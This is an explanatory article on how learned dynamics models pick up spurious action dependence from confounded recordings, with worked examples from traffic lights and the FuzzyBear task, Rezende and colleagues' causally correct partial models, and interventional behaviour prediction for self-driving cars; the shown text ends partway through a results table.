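# Spurious action dependence in learned dynamics models: how it arises and how planners should handle it

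## Dynamics models, planning and effects that do not depend on the action

A dynamics model, also called a transition model or world model, is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system, or the probabilities of its possible next states, from the current state and an action. Robots, driving software and other machines use these models to compare actions before carrying one out. Spurious action dependence is an error in which the model's prediction for a variable changes with the action although the action has no effect on that variable. For example, a driving model may predict a green light more confidently when the car is about to move, because the drivers in its training recordings tended to move off when they could tell that the light was about to change. Software that relies on this model will then drive forward as though doing so could turn the light green.

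### Fitting the model and planning with it

The training data for a dynamics model consists of triples of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. The state may be a few measured quantities such as joint angles and speeds, a camera image, or a compressed code for an image. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes the fitting as "essentially a supervised learning problem". The model takes the state and action as inputs, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to bring its predictions as close as it can to the recorded next states. Driving models usually use a longer history. The common formulation in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) is a probability distribution over the next observation given all the observations and actions so far. The recordings need not contain rewards. *LeWorldModel*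 (2026) learns from camera images and actions alone, and is given a goal only when planning starts.

A planner compares candidate actions by the outcomes a dynamics model predicts for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes the basic method. The planner runs each candidate sequence of actions through the model, computes the expected reward along the predicted states, and chooses the sequence with the highest expected reward. There are too many sequences to try them all, so many planners search with the cross-entropy method, as in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026). The planner samples action sequences at random, rolls each one out in the model, keeps those whose predicted final state is closest to the goal, and samples the next batch from a distribution fitted to the ones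 it kept.

Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, so planners tend to carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state and plan again. This loop is called model predictive control. *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (2017) describes it and adds that standard algorithms store the new triples and keep refitting the model to them.

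A search of this kind returns whichever action sequence the model rates highest, so it is likely to select an action because the model overestimates its benefit. The triples also do not show that actions are chosen differently during recording and planning. When the training data was recorded, the behaviour policy (the human or machine rule for choosing actions) usually chose each action for a reason. During planning, this policy is no longer involved, and the planner writes each candidate action into the model's input itself.

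### What actions affect and what the data covers

An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose future the agent's actions do not affect, such as the weather. The agent's actions can affect the future of a controllable variable, such as the speed of its own car. This distinction has a formal version for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) fits a forward model only for the driver's own car and replays the recorded log for everything else. Simulated actions therefore cannot change the surrounding traffic, so spurious action dependence cannot arise there.

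Holding the scene fixed in a simulator leaves out the reactions that other road users sometimes have to the car. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) points out that swerving towards a neighbouring car might cause its driver to respond, which such a simulator cannot show. A model that misses this response makes the opposite error to spurious action dependence. This error is called action insensitivity, and it means that the model's prediction fails to change with an action that does have an effect.

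Whether a variable is exogenous depends on which agent is acting. For a car at an ordinary junction, the timing of the traffic light is exogenous. In *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge* (2024), the agent is the signal controller and its action switches the light, so a model in which the light's next state did not depend on the action would be wrong.

Support is how well the training data covers an action in a given situation. An action can have poor support even when the data contains many examples of both the action and the situation, because the two may rarely occur together. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent must push a block to a target position. In the expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. The state therefore almost determines the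 action, and a model can predict the next state well while making little use of the action input. When Nam and colleagues substituted other actions in those states, the model's predictions changed less than they should have. The same model did badly on Avoid-T, where the agent has to stay away from the block, even though the movements this requires all occur in the training data.

Recordings in which actions follow closely from circumstances can lead a model to make either of two errors. If the model's inputs include the circumstances that drove the action, it may learn to ignore the action. If they don't, the action carries information about those circumstances, and the model can mistake their effects for effects of the action.

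### Conditional and interventional prediction

"The probability of the outcome given the action" can mean two different quantities. The conditional prediction, P(outcome | action), is the outcome's probability among recorded cases in which the action was taken. The interventional prediction, P(outcome | do(action)), is its probability when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* with sailors and scurvy. The conditional prediction describes the health of the sailors who ate fruit, while the interventional prediction describes the health of the whole crew if every sailor had to eat it. The two would differ if officers got most of the fruit and also the drier cabins.

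A planner sets the action itself, so it needs the interventional prediction, but a model fitted to recordings learns the conditional one. The two differ because of a confounder, a variable that influenced both the recorded action and the outcome, such as the sailors' rank. Confounders are hard to avoid even with careful data collection because, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes, recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible.

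Write a for the action, y for the outcome and z for the confounder. Then

P(y | a) = Σ_z P(z | a) P(y | z, a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z, a)

where Σ_z means a sum over the values of z. The last factor is the same in both lines and describes how the world works. Only the weights differ. The conditional prediction weights each value of z by how often it accompanied the action in the recordings, and by Bayes' rule P(z | a) is proportional to P(z) times the probability that the behaviour policy chose a when it saw z. Different drivers on the same road would therefore teach the model a different P(y | a). The interventional prediction uses the plain frequency of z, because an action set from outside carries no information about z.

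The second line is the backdoor adjustment, which *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) applies to dynamics models. It gives an interventional prediction from recordings alone if two conditions hold. First, the recorded z must block every path by which a confounder could link action and outcome, so that once z is fixed only the action's own effect connects them. Second, the data must have support, meaning that P(a | z) is above zero for every value of z that occurs. Otherwise there are no recorded cases from which to estimate P(y | z, a). Rezende and colleagues stress that if z is missing from the data, P(y | do(a)) generally cannot be recovered, however many recordings there are and however flexible the model.

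### A worked example

A car stands at a red light. Beside the light is a countdown, which reads "soon" or "late" with probability 1/2 each. On "soon" the light turns green at the next step and on "late" it stays red, whatever the car does. The recorded drivers saw the countdown, and they moved forward with probability 0.9 on "soon" and 0.1 on "late". The dynamics model receives the red light and the action as inputs but has no access to the countdown. Moving on green earns +1, moving on red −2, and waiting 0. In 1,000 approaches that follow these probabilities exactly, the record looks like this:

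| Countdown (hidden from the model) | Action | Cases | Next light | Reward per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soon | forward | 450 | green | +1 |
| soon | wait | 50 | green | 0 |
| late | forward | 50 | red | −2 |
| late | wait | 450 | red | 0 |

Drivers moved forward in 500 cases, and in 450 of them the light turned green:

P(green | forward) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

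The same calculation for waiting gives 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. A well-fitted model will therefore predict green with probability 0.9 if the car moves and 0.1 if it waits, although the car does not affect the light.

Now let a planner set the action to "forward" at every approach. The countdown still reads "soon" half the time, and the backdoor adjustment gives

P(green | do(forward)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

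with the same 0.5 for do(wait). By the model's figures, moving forward is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, which beats the 0 for waiting, so the planner moves. The world pays 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Regret is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best available one, and here it is 0.5 per approach, since a planner that cannot see the countdown would do best to wait.

The damage depends on the rewards as well as the model. Moving beats waiting whenever the probability of green exceeds 2/3, a threshold that falls between 0.5 and 0.9. If the penalty for moving on red were only 0.5, the threshold would drop to 1/3. Both probabilities would then exceed it, so the planner would choose the right action even though the model would be just as wrong about the light.

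Now suppose the model also receives the countdown as an input, so it learns a separate probability for each row of the table. On "soon", the light turned green in all 450 cases of moving and all 50 cases of waiting. On "late", it never turned green, whichever action the driver took. The model therefore predicts green with probability 1 on "soon" and 0 on "late", whatever the action. A planner using this model moves on "soon" and waits on "late", for an average reward of 0.5. The recorded drivers averaged only 0.35 because of occasional lapses.

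Even this repair depends on the 50 cases in which somebody moved on "late". If the drivers had never done so, the third row would be empty and P(green | late, forward) would be undefined. A neural network would still return a number for that input, but the data would not constrain it.

Without the countdown, a learner cannot tell from the recordings that something is wrong. Suppose that at another junction, a sensor in the road detects a car moving forward and turns the light green with probability 0.9, against 0.1 for a car that waits. If drivers there move half the time, actions and lights occur together in the same proportions as at the first junction, yet moving forward really is worth 0.7. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves the general point with a more extreme pair of worlds. A demonstrator sees a fair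 coin flip that is hidden from the learner, and takes action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. The outcome equals the action in one world and the coin in the other, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The recordings are identical, but setting the action to 1 produces outcome 1 with certainty in the first world and with probability 1/2 in the second.

### When the two predictions agree

Many recordings do not have this problem. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that the conditional and interventional means agree for every action with support if the behaviour policy chose its actions from information that the model also receives, plus randomness unrelated to the outcomes. An autopilot that steers a boat using the same camera as the model, with some random exploration added, meets this condition. A skipper who steers against a current that the model cannot observe violates it.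 Hidden disturbances cause the problem only when they also influence the action. The same current moves the autopilot's boat, but the model averages over its effect.

Support is a separate requirement. An autopilot that never turns hard satisfies the condition on information but leaves no evidence about hard turns. Inspecting the recordings can reveal missing support, but it cannot confirm that the behaviour policy had no private information. Confirming that requires knowing how the data was collected. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, add the condition of consistency, meaning that the outcome recorded for an action is the one that action would produce if someone set it. They write that the model's output is "only a predictive conditional" where such conditions fail.

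### Accurate on its data and misleading to a planner

The model at the junction fits its training objective correctly. *Counterfactual World Models* includes the standard result that the conditional mean minimises squared error, and the conditional means here are 0.9 and 0.1. On a fresh test set from the same drivers, this misleading model would have a mean squared error of 0.09. A model that correctly treats the light as independent of the car, and predicts 0.5 for both actions, would score worse, at 0.25, even though it is better for planning. More data from the same drivers would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

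The predicted 0.7 is the correct average for what the recorded drivers earned when they moved forward. The planner errs by applying it to all the approaches where those drivers would have looked at the countdown and waited.

A model can thus be perfectly accurate on its training distribution and still mislead a planner. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) warn in *I Act Therefore I Am* that models that predict compressed representations of future images can likewise forecast well from statistical correlations without recovering the mechanisms behind them. Gaps in the data can have a similar result even without a confounder. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), existing driving models tend to generate overly optimistic futures in dangerous scenes because they were trained mostly on routine driving. A model also trained on real accident videos does depict the collisions,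 and it leads to better choices of action in safety-critical driving.

### Where the error comes from

Spurious action dependence arises most directly when whoever chose the recorded actions was responding to information that the model lacks, as at the junction. A model that receives the whole planned trajectory in advance can use it as evidence about the future, much as the simulator of Goff and colleagues, when given recorded images and vehicle positions from some seconds ahead, turns a traffic light green to fit them. Some planners look for actions that go together with a good outcome, so they can select actions that merely accompanied good luck. In a limited dataset, some actions will coincide with unrelated events by chance, and a network that can use every input will tend to use those coincidences too. Finally, when video has no record of actions, a latent action (an action code inferred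 from successive frames) can encode background events that no action caused.

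## Recorded actions that responded to information the model lacks

At the junction, the recordings left out the countdown that the drivers had seen. The same error can arise even when an agent has recorded everything it observed, because many dynamics models are designed to skip most of those observations. Rezende and colleagues traced the error to this design and developed a fix for agents that learn from their own past behaviour.

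### Partial models

An agent that plans from camera images could use a model that generates every image between now and the reward, but this is slow, and much of the computation goes into visual details that don't affect the choice of action. A partial model leaves out some of the observations. The simplest kind takes the agent's current state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the reward at the end without predicting the observations along the way. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the game-playing program MuZero as a well-known example of a partial model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero's model, which predicts only the aspects of the future that matter directly for planning.

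The agent that produced the training data did observe what happened along the way, and it chose its later actions accordingly. Any information that its policy used and the model does not receive is therefore a confounder for that model. To see how the behaviour policy gets into the predictions, take a sequence of two actions. The agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, finds itself in situation s₁, takes action a₁ and receives reward r. A partial model that fits its data perfectly learns

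P(r | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ_s₁ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) P(r | s₁, a₁)

By Bayes' rule, the weight on each situation is

P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) / Σ_s′ P(s′ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s′)

where π(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that the behaviour policy chose a₁ in situation s₁, and s′ runs over all the situations that could have followed a₀. The action a₁ comes after s₁ and cannot change it, yet the weight depends on a₁. The interventional prediction uses the plain weight P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) instead. The two weights coincide if the policy is equally likely to choose a₁ in every situation, because π then cancels.

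This error occurs only if the environment is partly random. If s₀ and a₀ fully determine s₁, the later action adds no information about s₁. A partial model also predicts correctly on average when the simulated actions come from the behaviour policy, but its predictions become wrong when a planner tries other actions.

### FuzzyBear

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small decision task called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability 1/2. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The partial model predicts the reward from the two actions, such as "visit forest" and "hug", without any information about the bear.

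An agent that hugs whatever it meets earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. Now suppose that the agent in the training data hugged 95% of the teddies it met and 5% of the grizzlies. The model learns

P(teddy | forest, hug) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

predicted reward for hugging = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925

The bear is already there when the agent decides what to do, but the model assigns a high probability to it being a teddy if the agent plans to hug it. This is spurious action dependence, because the kind of bear was fixed before the action.

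A second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, adds the option of staying home for a certain reward of 0.6. Staying home is the best choice, because even an agent that hugs every teddy and runs from every grizzly earns only 0.5 on average in the forest. A planner with the partial model values the forest at 0.925, so it goes there. If it then hugs the bear without looking, as planned, it earns 0.25 on average, a regret of 0.35. If it looks at the bear and replans, it can earn up to 0.5, which lowers the regret to 0.1. Replanning at every step therefore helps here, but it cannot reverse the decision to enter the forest.

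How badly the model misleads the planner depends on how well the recorded agent chose what to hug. If p is the share of recorded hugs that went to teddies, the model's estimate of the value of hugging is 1.5p − 0.5, which exceeds 0.6 once p is above about 73%. Data from an agent that hugged at random would have produced the correct estimate, 0.25.

Replacing 0.925 with the interventional figure of 0.25 would keep this planner at home, but it would not fully solve the problem. The 0.25 is the expected reward for an agent that commits to hugging in advance, and the real agent will see the bear before it decides. If staying home gave a reward of 0.4, a planner that used 0.25 would stay there and miss the 0.5 available in the forest. The model has to let the simulated agent respond to what it encounters, without letting the planner's choice of action determine what that is.

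### The repair

Several methods avoid the error, but most require a lot of data or computation. The agent could choose its actions without regard to the situation while collecting data, but it would then need an enormous amount of experience to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment. The model could generate every observation, which is slow and gives a tree search far too many branches. Engineers could also reweight the recorded cases to imitate a new policy, but they would have to refit the model for each policy they try, and the estimates become very noisy when the new policy differs much from the old one.

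Rezende and colleagues instead use the fact that engineers control the agent's program. Between the agent's internal state and its action, the program computes intermediate quantities. If the whole influence of the state on the action passes through one of these quantities, that quantity can serve as the z in the backdoor adjustment. Once z is known, the action reveals nothing more about what the agent saw. The procedure then has three steps:

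1. While acting, the agent computes z from its state and draws its action from a distribution that depends only on z. It stores z along with the action and the reward.
2. During training, the model learns to predict z at each step from the simulated history so far, as well as the reward. Both z and the action then become part of that history.
3. During planning, the model supplies possible values of z with their probabilities, and the planner chooses an action in response to each one.

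The planner never gets to choose z, so it cannot select a favourable bear. For the forest, it computes

value of forest = Σ_z P(z | forest) max_a E[r | forest, z, a]

where E means the average. The uncorrected model gives the planner max_a E[r | forest, a] instead.

FuzzyBear shows the difference when z is the intended action, meaning the one that the policy picks before exploration noise occasionally replaces it with a random action. Suppose that the agent intends to hug 95% of teddies and 5% of grizzlies:

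| Intended action | Probability | Chance of a teddy | Value of hugging | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hug | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0 |
| run | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.425 | 0 |

The planner hugs when the intention is to hug and runs otherwise, so the forest is worth 0.5 × 0.925 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4625. This is less than 0.6, so the planner stays home. The table still correctly lists 0.925 as the value of hugging when the agent has seen the bear and wants to hug it. The uncorrected model treats this value as available on every visit, while the corrected model gives it a probability of 1/2.

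The value of −0.425 can only come from cases in which the agent meant to run but hugged the bear. If the agent always carried out its intention, the data would contain no examples of overriding it, so the repair requires exploration noise. In the tree-search experiments, a random action replaced the intended one with probability 0.01. As long as there is some noise, the amount does not affect the predictions of a perfectly fitted corrected model. With data from an otherwise perfect FuzzyBear agent, however, the uncorrected model's value for the forest falls from nearly 1 with very little noise to 0.25 when every action is random.

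### Choosing what to record

Choosing z means trading off how much it reveals about the situation against how hard it is to predict. The agent's whole internal state reveals the most, but it is a long vector that the model must learn to generate, and its irrelevant details add noise to the simulations.

If the list of possible actions is fixed, z can be the vector of probabilities that the policy assigns to them. This vector is much shorter, but it distinguishes two situations only if the policy assigns different probabilities in them. It is also continuous, so a tree search cannot list all its values.

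The intended action suits tree search best because it has only as many values as there are actions, however complicated the images are. However, the planner cannot distinguish between situations in which the agent intends the same action. In the table, it cannot pick out the few grizzlies that the agent was about to hug, so it values the forest at 0.4625 instead of 0.5.

A compromise is to sort a richer variable, such as the observation, into a few clusters and use the cluster number as z. Rezende and colleagues caution that the cluster number may not capture everything that influenced the action. Whatever it misses can still be a confounder.

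### The experiments

In their first test, Rezende and colleagues trained no models. They generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated exactly what each kind of model would learn from unlimited data, which separates the effect of confounding from fitting errors. The uncorrected model became more optimistic as the behaviour policy improved. When the data come from an agent that always treats the bear correctly, the model's value for the forest is 1, twice what anyone can earn there. With bad policies, the model was too pessimistic. If the agent hugs only grizzlies, every recorded hug ends badly, and no action is better than running away under the uncorrected model.

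The corrected model's value was never below what the behaviour policy earned, and an agent could achieve that value in the real environment. The model can learn even from the agent that hugs only grizzlies, because that agent's intentions always show which type of bear it has met. The planner does the opposite of what the agent intends and earns 0.5. On AvoidFuzzyBear, the planner using the corrected model stayed home for every random policy.

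The next experiments used neural networks and tree search. Expectimax is a tree search that chooses the best option at each of the agent's decisions and averages over the outcomes of chance events. On AvoidFuzzyBear, expectimax with the uncorrected model consistently chose the forest once it searched three levels deep, far enough to include the second action. The models with a suitable z solved the task.

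In another experiment on the same problem, the agent learned a policy entirely from simulated experience. The training data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and responded correctly to the bear with probability 0.9. With the uncorrected model, the policy earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more than 0.6. With the corrected model, the policy earned 0.6, as predicted.

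MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts, is a more demanding test because nobody designed it to exhibit this error. All the models learned from data generated by the same pretrained player, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. Both expectimax and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree by repeated sampling, scored visibly lower with the uncorrected model. With the corrected model, Monte Carlo tree search found a much better policy than the pretrained player's.

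The last environment was a T-shaped 3D maze. Food appears at random on the left or right, and a trained agent goes to the side where it sees it. The model received three frames that did not show where the food was, then generated video for the actions the agent had taken. Because the agent usually turned towards food, an uncorrected model can treat the turn as evidence of food there, and it generated food too often. The corrected model used policy probabilities as z and generated food in about half of its rollouts, which matches the random placement. When the researchers supplied the agent's real z values instead of letting the model sample them, it generated food consistently. This shows that z contained the information about the food's location, and the planner could not control z.

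The correction weakened later in training, and the corrected model also began to generate too much food. By then the policy probabilities almost determined the action, so the data contained few cases of the agent turning the other way. Rezende and colleagues say that keeping some exploration noise throughout training avoids this.

### What the repair cannot do

A corrected model can simulate only policies that respond to the starting state, the earlier actions and z. If z is the intended action, engineers who want to evaluate a policy that responds to the size of the bear would have to collect new data with that policy and retrain the model. A model that generates every observation does not have this restriction. The repair also protects predictions only against changes in the agent's policy. If grizzlies became more common in the forest, the corrected model would be wrong until it had learned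 from new data.

Rezende and colleagues examined MuZero's search trees to find out why it performed better in random environments than its uncorrected model would suggest. At each point in the tree, MuZero estimates the total future reward. The estimate for "visit forest" alone is correct, because the model has all the information the agent had when it chose that action. Confounding enters only one step later, with "visit forest, hug". The correct first estimate makes the search less likely to enter the forest. MuZero also averages its estimates over the whole branch, so the correct one keeps a noticeable weight until the search has run many simulations. A learned policy that rarely chooses the forest also steers the search away from it. Adding chance outcomes to the tree helps even when the uncorrected model does not use them, because the extra branches keep the search shallow.

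These features reduce the problem but don't remove it, and they help less as the search gets deeper. A planner with an uncorrected model can therefore make worse decisions when it has more computing time.

A later version, Stochastic MuZero, includes random events in its model. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), it first predicts the situation just after the agent's move and then a chance outcome, represented by a learned code. It averaged about 510,000 points in the number puzzle 2048, comparable to other learning methods. Such a code could serve the same purpose as z if it captured everything about the random event that the agent later responded to. The warning about cluster numbers also applies to this code.

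### Recordings of other agents

The repair requires access to the program that chose the actions. Data from other agents is harder to handle because nobody can look up a doctor's policy probabilities or a driver's intended action. The example of two worlds with identical recordings showed that this problem has no general solution. Yu also proves that in some families of environments, every learner that has only the recordings must have positive regret in at least one environment in the family. Methods for such data therefore need an additional assumption, a more cautious planner or some influence over how the data is collected.

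*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) considers medical records in which the doctor knew something about the patient that nobody wrote down. The method uses earlier and current observations as proxies, meaning recorded variables that carry traces of the hidden one. It assumes that these traces are distinct enough for matrix algebra to recover the hidden variable's average effect on the reward. It also assumes that the hidden variable persists over time, because if it were drawn afresh at every step, earlier observations would contain no trace of its current value.

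They tested this on a simulated intensive-care patient with four possible health states and a hidden risk profile, either low or high. The uncorrected model fitted single steps well, but its predictions drifted from the truth over the nine simulated hours. The corrected model's error was smaller from the second step onwards, though the resulting policy earned only about 1.4% more. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this simulation, because the proof requires the matrix linking observed states to full states to be invertible. Four health states and two risk profiles make eight full states, and an eight-by-four matrix has no ordinary inverse.

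Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the learner more cautious. They use Q-learning, which estimates each action's value directly, without a dynamics model, but the confounding is the same. Their demonstrator sees the whole screen while playing Atari games, but part of the screen is masked in the recordings the learner receives. In Pong, the demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner cannot see the opponent, so centre shots look better than they are.

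The algorithm updates the value of the demonstrator's action as usual. For every action the demonstrator did not take, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. This produces a lower bound on each action's value, which is low for actions the demonstrator rarely chose. Across twelve games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the algorithm averaged 1.04, while standard Q-learning from the same demonstrations averaged 0.10.

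Confounding probably accounts for only part of this difference. Much of it may reflect how slowly the standard method learns from a masked screen. A standard learner that played the masked games itself, and so had no confounded data, reached 0.13 in the same number of steps. Li and colleagues note that it usually began to improve after about three times as many steps.

Researchers who can influence the demonstrators can add randomness to the recorded actions. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, did this in simulated tasks where several agents coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The agents' intentions are hidden, and a model can learn their habits of coordination as if they were laws of the environment. The researchers mixed random actions into the demonstrations and tested the models on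 agents that behaved very differently from the demonstrators. Prediction errors fell steadily as the share of random actions rose, by up to a factor of about 100 in a navigation task. Adding more demonstrations without more randomness made little difference.

Ghosh and colleagues also gave some models a map of which variables influence which, estimated from the same data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better maps made better predictions, but this correlation disappeared among models with equal amounts of randomness. The map still helped when the agents could see only part of the environment or its layout changed.

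Their setting is easier than the junction in one respect, because they assume that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, which the recordings contain. The junction violates this assumption because the countdown, which the driver sees but the model doesn't, also determines the light. Random actions would still help at the junction, since they carry no information about the countdown, but the model would have to be trained only on those actions or be given labels showing which actions were random.

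Randomness also has drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues derive an error bound in which the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, and they found that very high levels of randomness made some models worse in changed environments. They advise against adding uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

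## Models that are given the whole planned trajectory in advance

A self-driving car has to predict what other drivers will do, which partly depends on the path it takes. Many systems therefore use conditional behaviour prediction, in which a model receives one vehicle's entire future path and forecasts how the vehicles around it will move. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, named the task and trained such a model on recorded drives. In 95% of the training examples, the model received the path one vehicle later took, and it learned to predict the neighbouring vehicles' paths. Knowing that path reduced the prediction error by about 10%.

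To plan, the software replaces the recorded path with its own candidate path and treats the forecast as the other drivers' reaction to it. But the recorded path was partly a reaction to those drivers. It contains information about what they did, so the model forecasts their behaviour as if they had known the plan in advance.

### Why planners need the path

Leaving the path out causes the opposite error, action insensitivity. A planner that uses one fixed forecast for all its candidate paths assumes that nobody will respond to its car. In a dense lane, this forecast may never contain a gap, so the car waits indefinitely. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

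*Deep Structured Reactive Planning* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2021) compared two planners built on the same learned model in simulated merges and turns through traffic. One made a separate forecast for each candidate path, and the other used a single forecast for all of them. In the CARLA simulator, the planner with separate forecasts completed 70% of its manoeuvres, against 46% for the other. In a second simulator, the figures were 82% and 70%. Both planners had the same collision rate, 5% in CARLA and 3.5% in the second simulator. Other drivers do respond to the robot car, so a good model has to keep this influence while removing any dependence on the planned path that only reflects how the recorded drivers adapted to one another.

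### Real and overstated influence

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. A robot car and a human driver approach a crossing. At the first step, the human slows down with probability 0.3. At the second, the robot car enters the crossing or waits. At the third, if the human has not slowed, they brake with probability 0.5 if the robot car has entered, and drive on if it has waited. In the recordings, a person drove the robot car and entered with probability 0.9 if the other driver had slowed and 0.1 otherwise.

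| Probability that the human... | Robot car enters | Robot car waits |
|---|---|---|
| slowed at the first step, conditional | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| slowed at the first step, interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| gives way in the end, conditional | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| gives way in the end, interventional | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Entering causes a 0.35 increase in the chance that the human gives way, but the conditional forecast shows an increase of 0.85. The extra 0.50 arises because, in the recordings, the human's slowing also led the other car to enter. A forecast made without the robot's path would give about 0.34 in both columns and miss the effect of entering.

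The first two rows show the error most clearly. The human slows or keeps going at the first step, before the robot car acts at the second, so the robot's action cannot affect the first step. A model has spurious action dependence if its forecast for the first step changes with the robot's action at the second.

The same reasoning applies to paths of any length. Write h for the human's path, r for the robot's path, and "past" for the motion of both cars before step t. If the two cars respond only to each other's visible motion, then

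P(h | r) ∝ Π_t P(h_t | past) × P(r_t | past)

P(h | do(r)) = Π_t P(h_t | past)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and Π_t means a product over all the steps. The extra factor in the first line, P(r_t | past), is the behaviour policy of whoever drove the robot car in the recordings. It favours human paths that would have led that driver to do what the robot now plans to do. In the second line, each step of the human's path depends only on earlier steps of the robot's path. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, gave the task of learning this second distribution the name in their title.

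The rule about time still allows other drivers to anticipate, because their guesses depend on motion they have already seen. If the robot car slows down or moves towards the edge of its lane, for example, a driver behind it may guess that it is about to turn.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot car that has stopped behind another vehicle and considers driving forward into the space that vehicle occupies. In recordings, cars in this position move forward when the vehicle in front does. A model that receives the whole plan can therefore predict that the vehicle in front will move away, which makes the plan look safe. If the robot car follows the plan and the other vehicle stays put, they will collide.

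### The two-car simulation

Tang and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation where they could compute both distributions. A human's car and a robot's car each start 15 m from a crossing point, the human's travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s. Both normally follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers speed up and brake, with some random variation. The car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has priority. At first this is the human's car, which would arrive in 1.9 seconds, while the robot's would take 3 seconds.

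The robot then considers an aggressive plan to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. It would arrive after 1.75 seconds, only just before a human driving at a steady 8 m/s. Tang and colleagues computed the conditional forecast from simulations in which both cars followed the driver formula, giving more weight to runs in which the robot's motion matched the plan. To find out what would really happen, they made the robot carry out the plan regardless of what the human did. Each distribution came from 10,000 trials.

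In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot executes the plan, the human sometimes fails to yield, and some trials end in a collision. The humans who do yield start braking much later than forecast.

The driver formula explains the gap. A robot car that follows it is unlikely to accelerate hard towards the crossing unless the human has already slowed enough to lose priority, so the aggressive path is evidence that the human slowed early. As at the junction with the hidden countdown, the forecast was the correct conditional distribution, so more data would not have removed the error. Replanning can come too late, because the robot car is already accelerating by the time it sees that the human hasn't slowed.

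### A test for leakage from later actions

For real traffic, nobody has the true interventional distribution to compare with a model's forecasts. Tang and colleagues therefore test a property that any such distribution must have, namely that later parts of the robot's path should not improve forecasts for earlier moments.

The test uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Here the contributors are segments of the robot's path, and the result is the reduction in prediction error. The procedure is as follows:

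1. Split the robot's six-second path into three segments of two seconds each.
2. Give the model every possible combination of true segments. Fill the gaps with samples from another model that predicts the robot's path without being told it.
3. For each combination, measure the error of the forecast for the other vehicles over the first two seconds only.
4. For each segment, average the reduction in error from adding it to the various combinations of the others.

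If e(·) is the error when the model has the true segments listed in brackets, the value of the second segment is

φ₂ = ⅓[e(none) − e(2)] + ⅙[e(1) − e(1,2)] + ⅙[e(3) − e(2,3)] + ⅓[e(1,3) − e(1,2,3)]

The first segment may have a positive value, because other drivers can react to what the robot does in those two seconds. The second and third should have values near zero.

Tang and colleagues applied the test to the forecasting model from *Trajectron++* (2020), which can take the robot's planned path as an optional input. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The planned path enters the model through three channels. The first supplies the path step by step as the model generates the forecast, so later parts of the plan do not affect earlier parts of the forecast. The second is active only during training. Before the forecast begins, the third compresses the whole path into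 a code that helps determine which kind of future the model will generate, so the end of the plan can influence the forecast for the first moment. Tang and colleagues compared the original model with a version in which they masked the third channel.

| | Original model | Leak masked |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the path from 0 to 2 s | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
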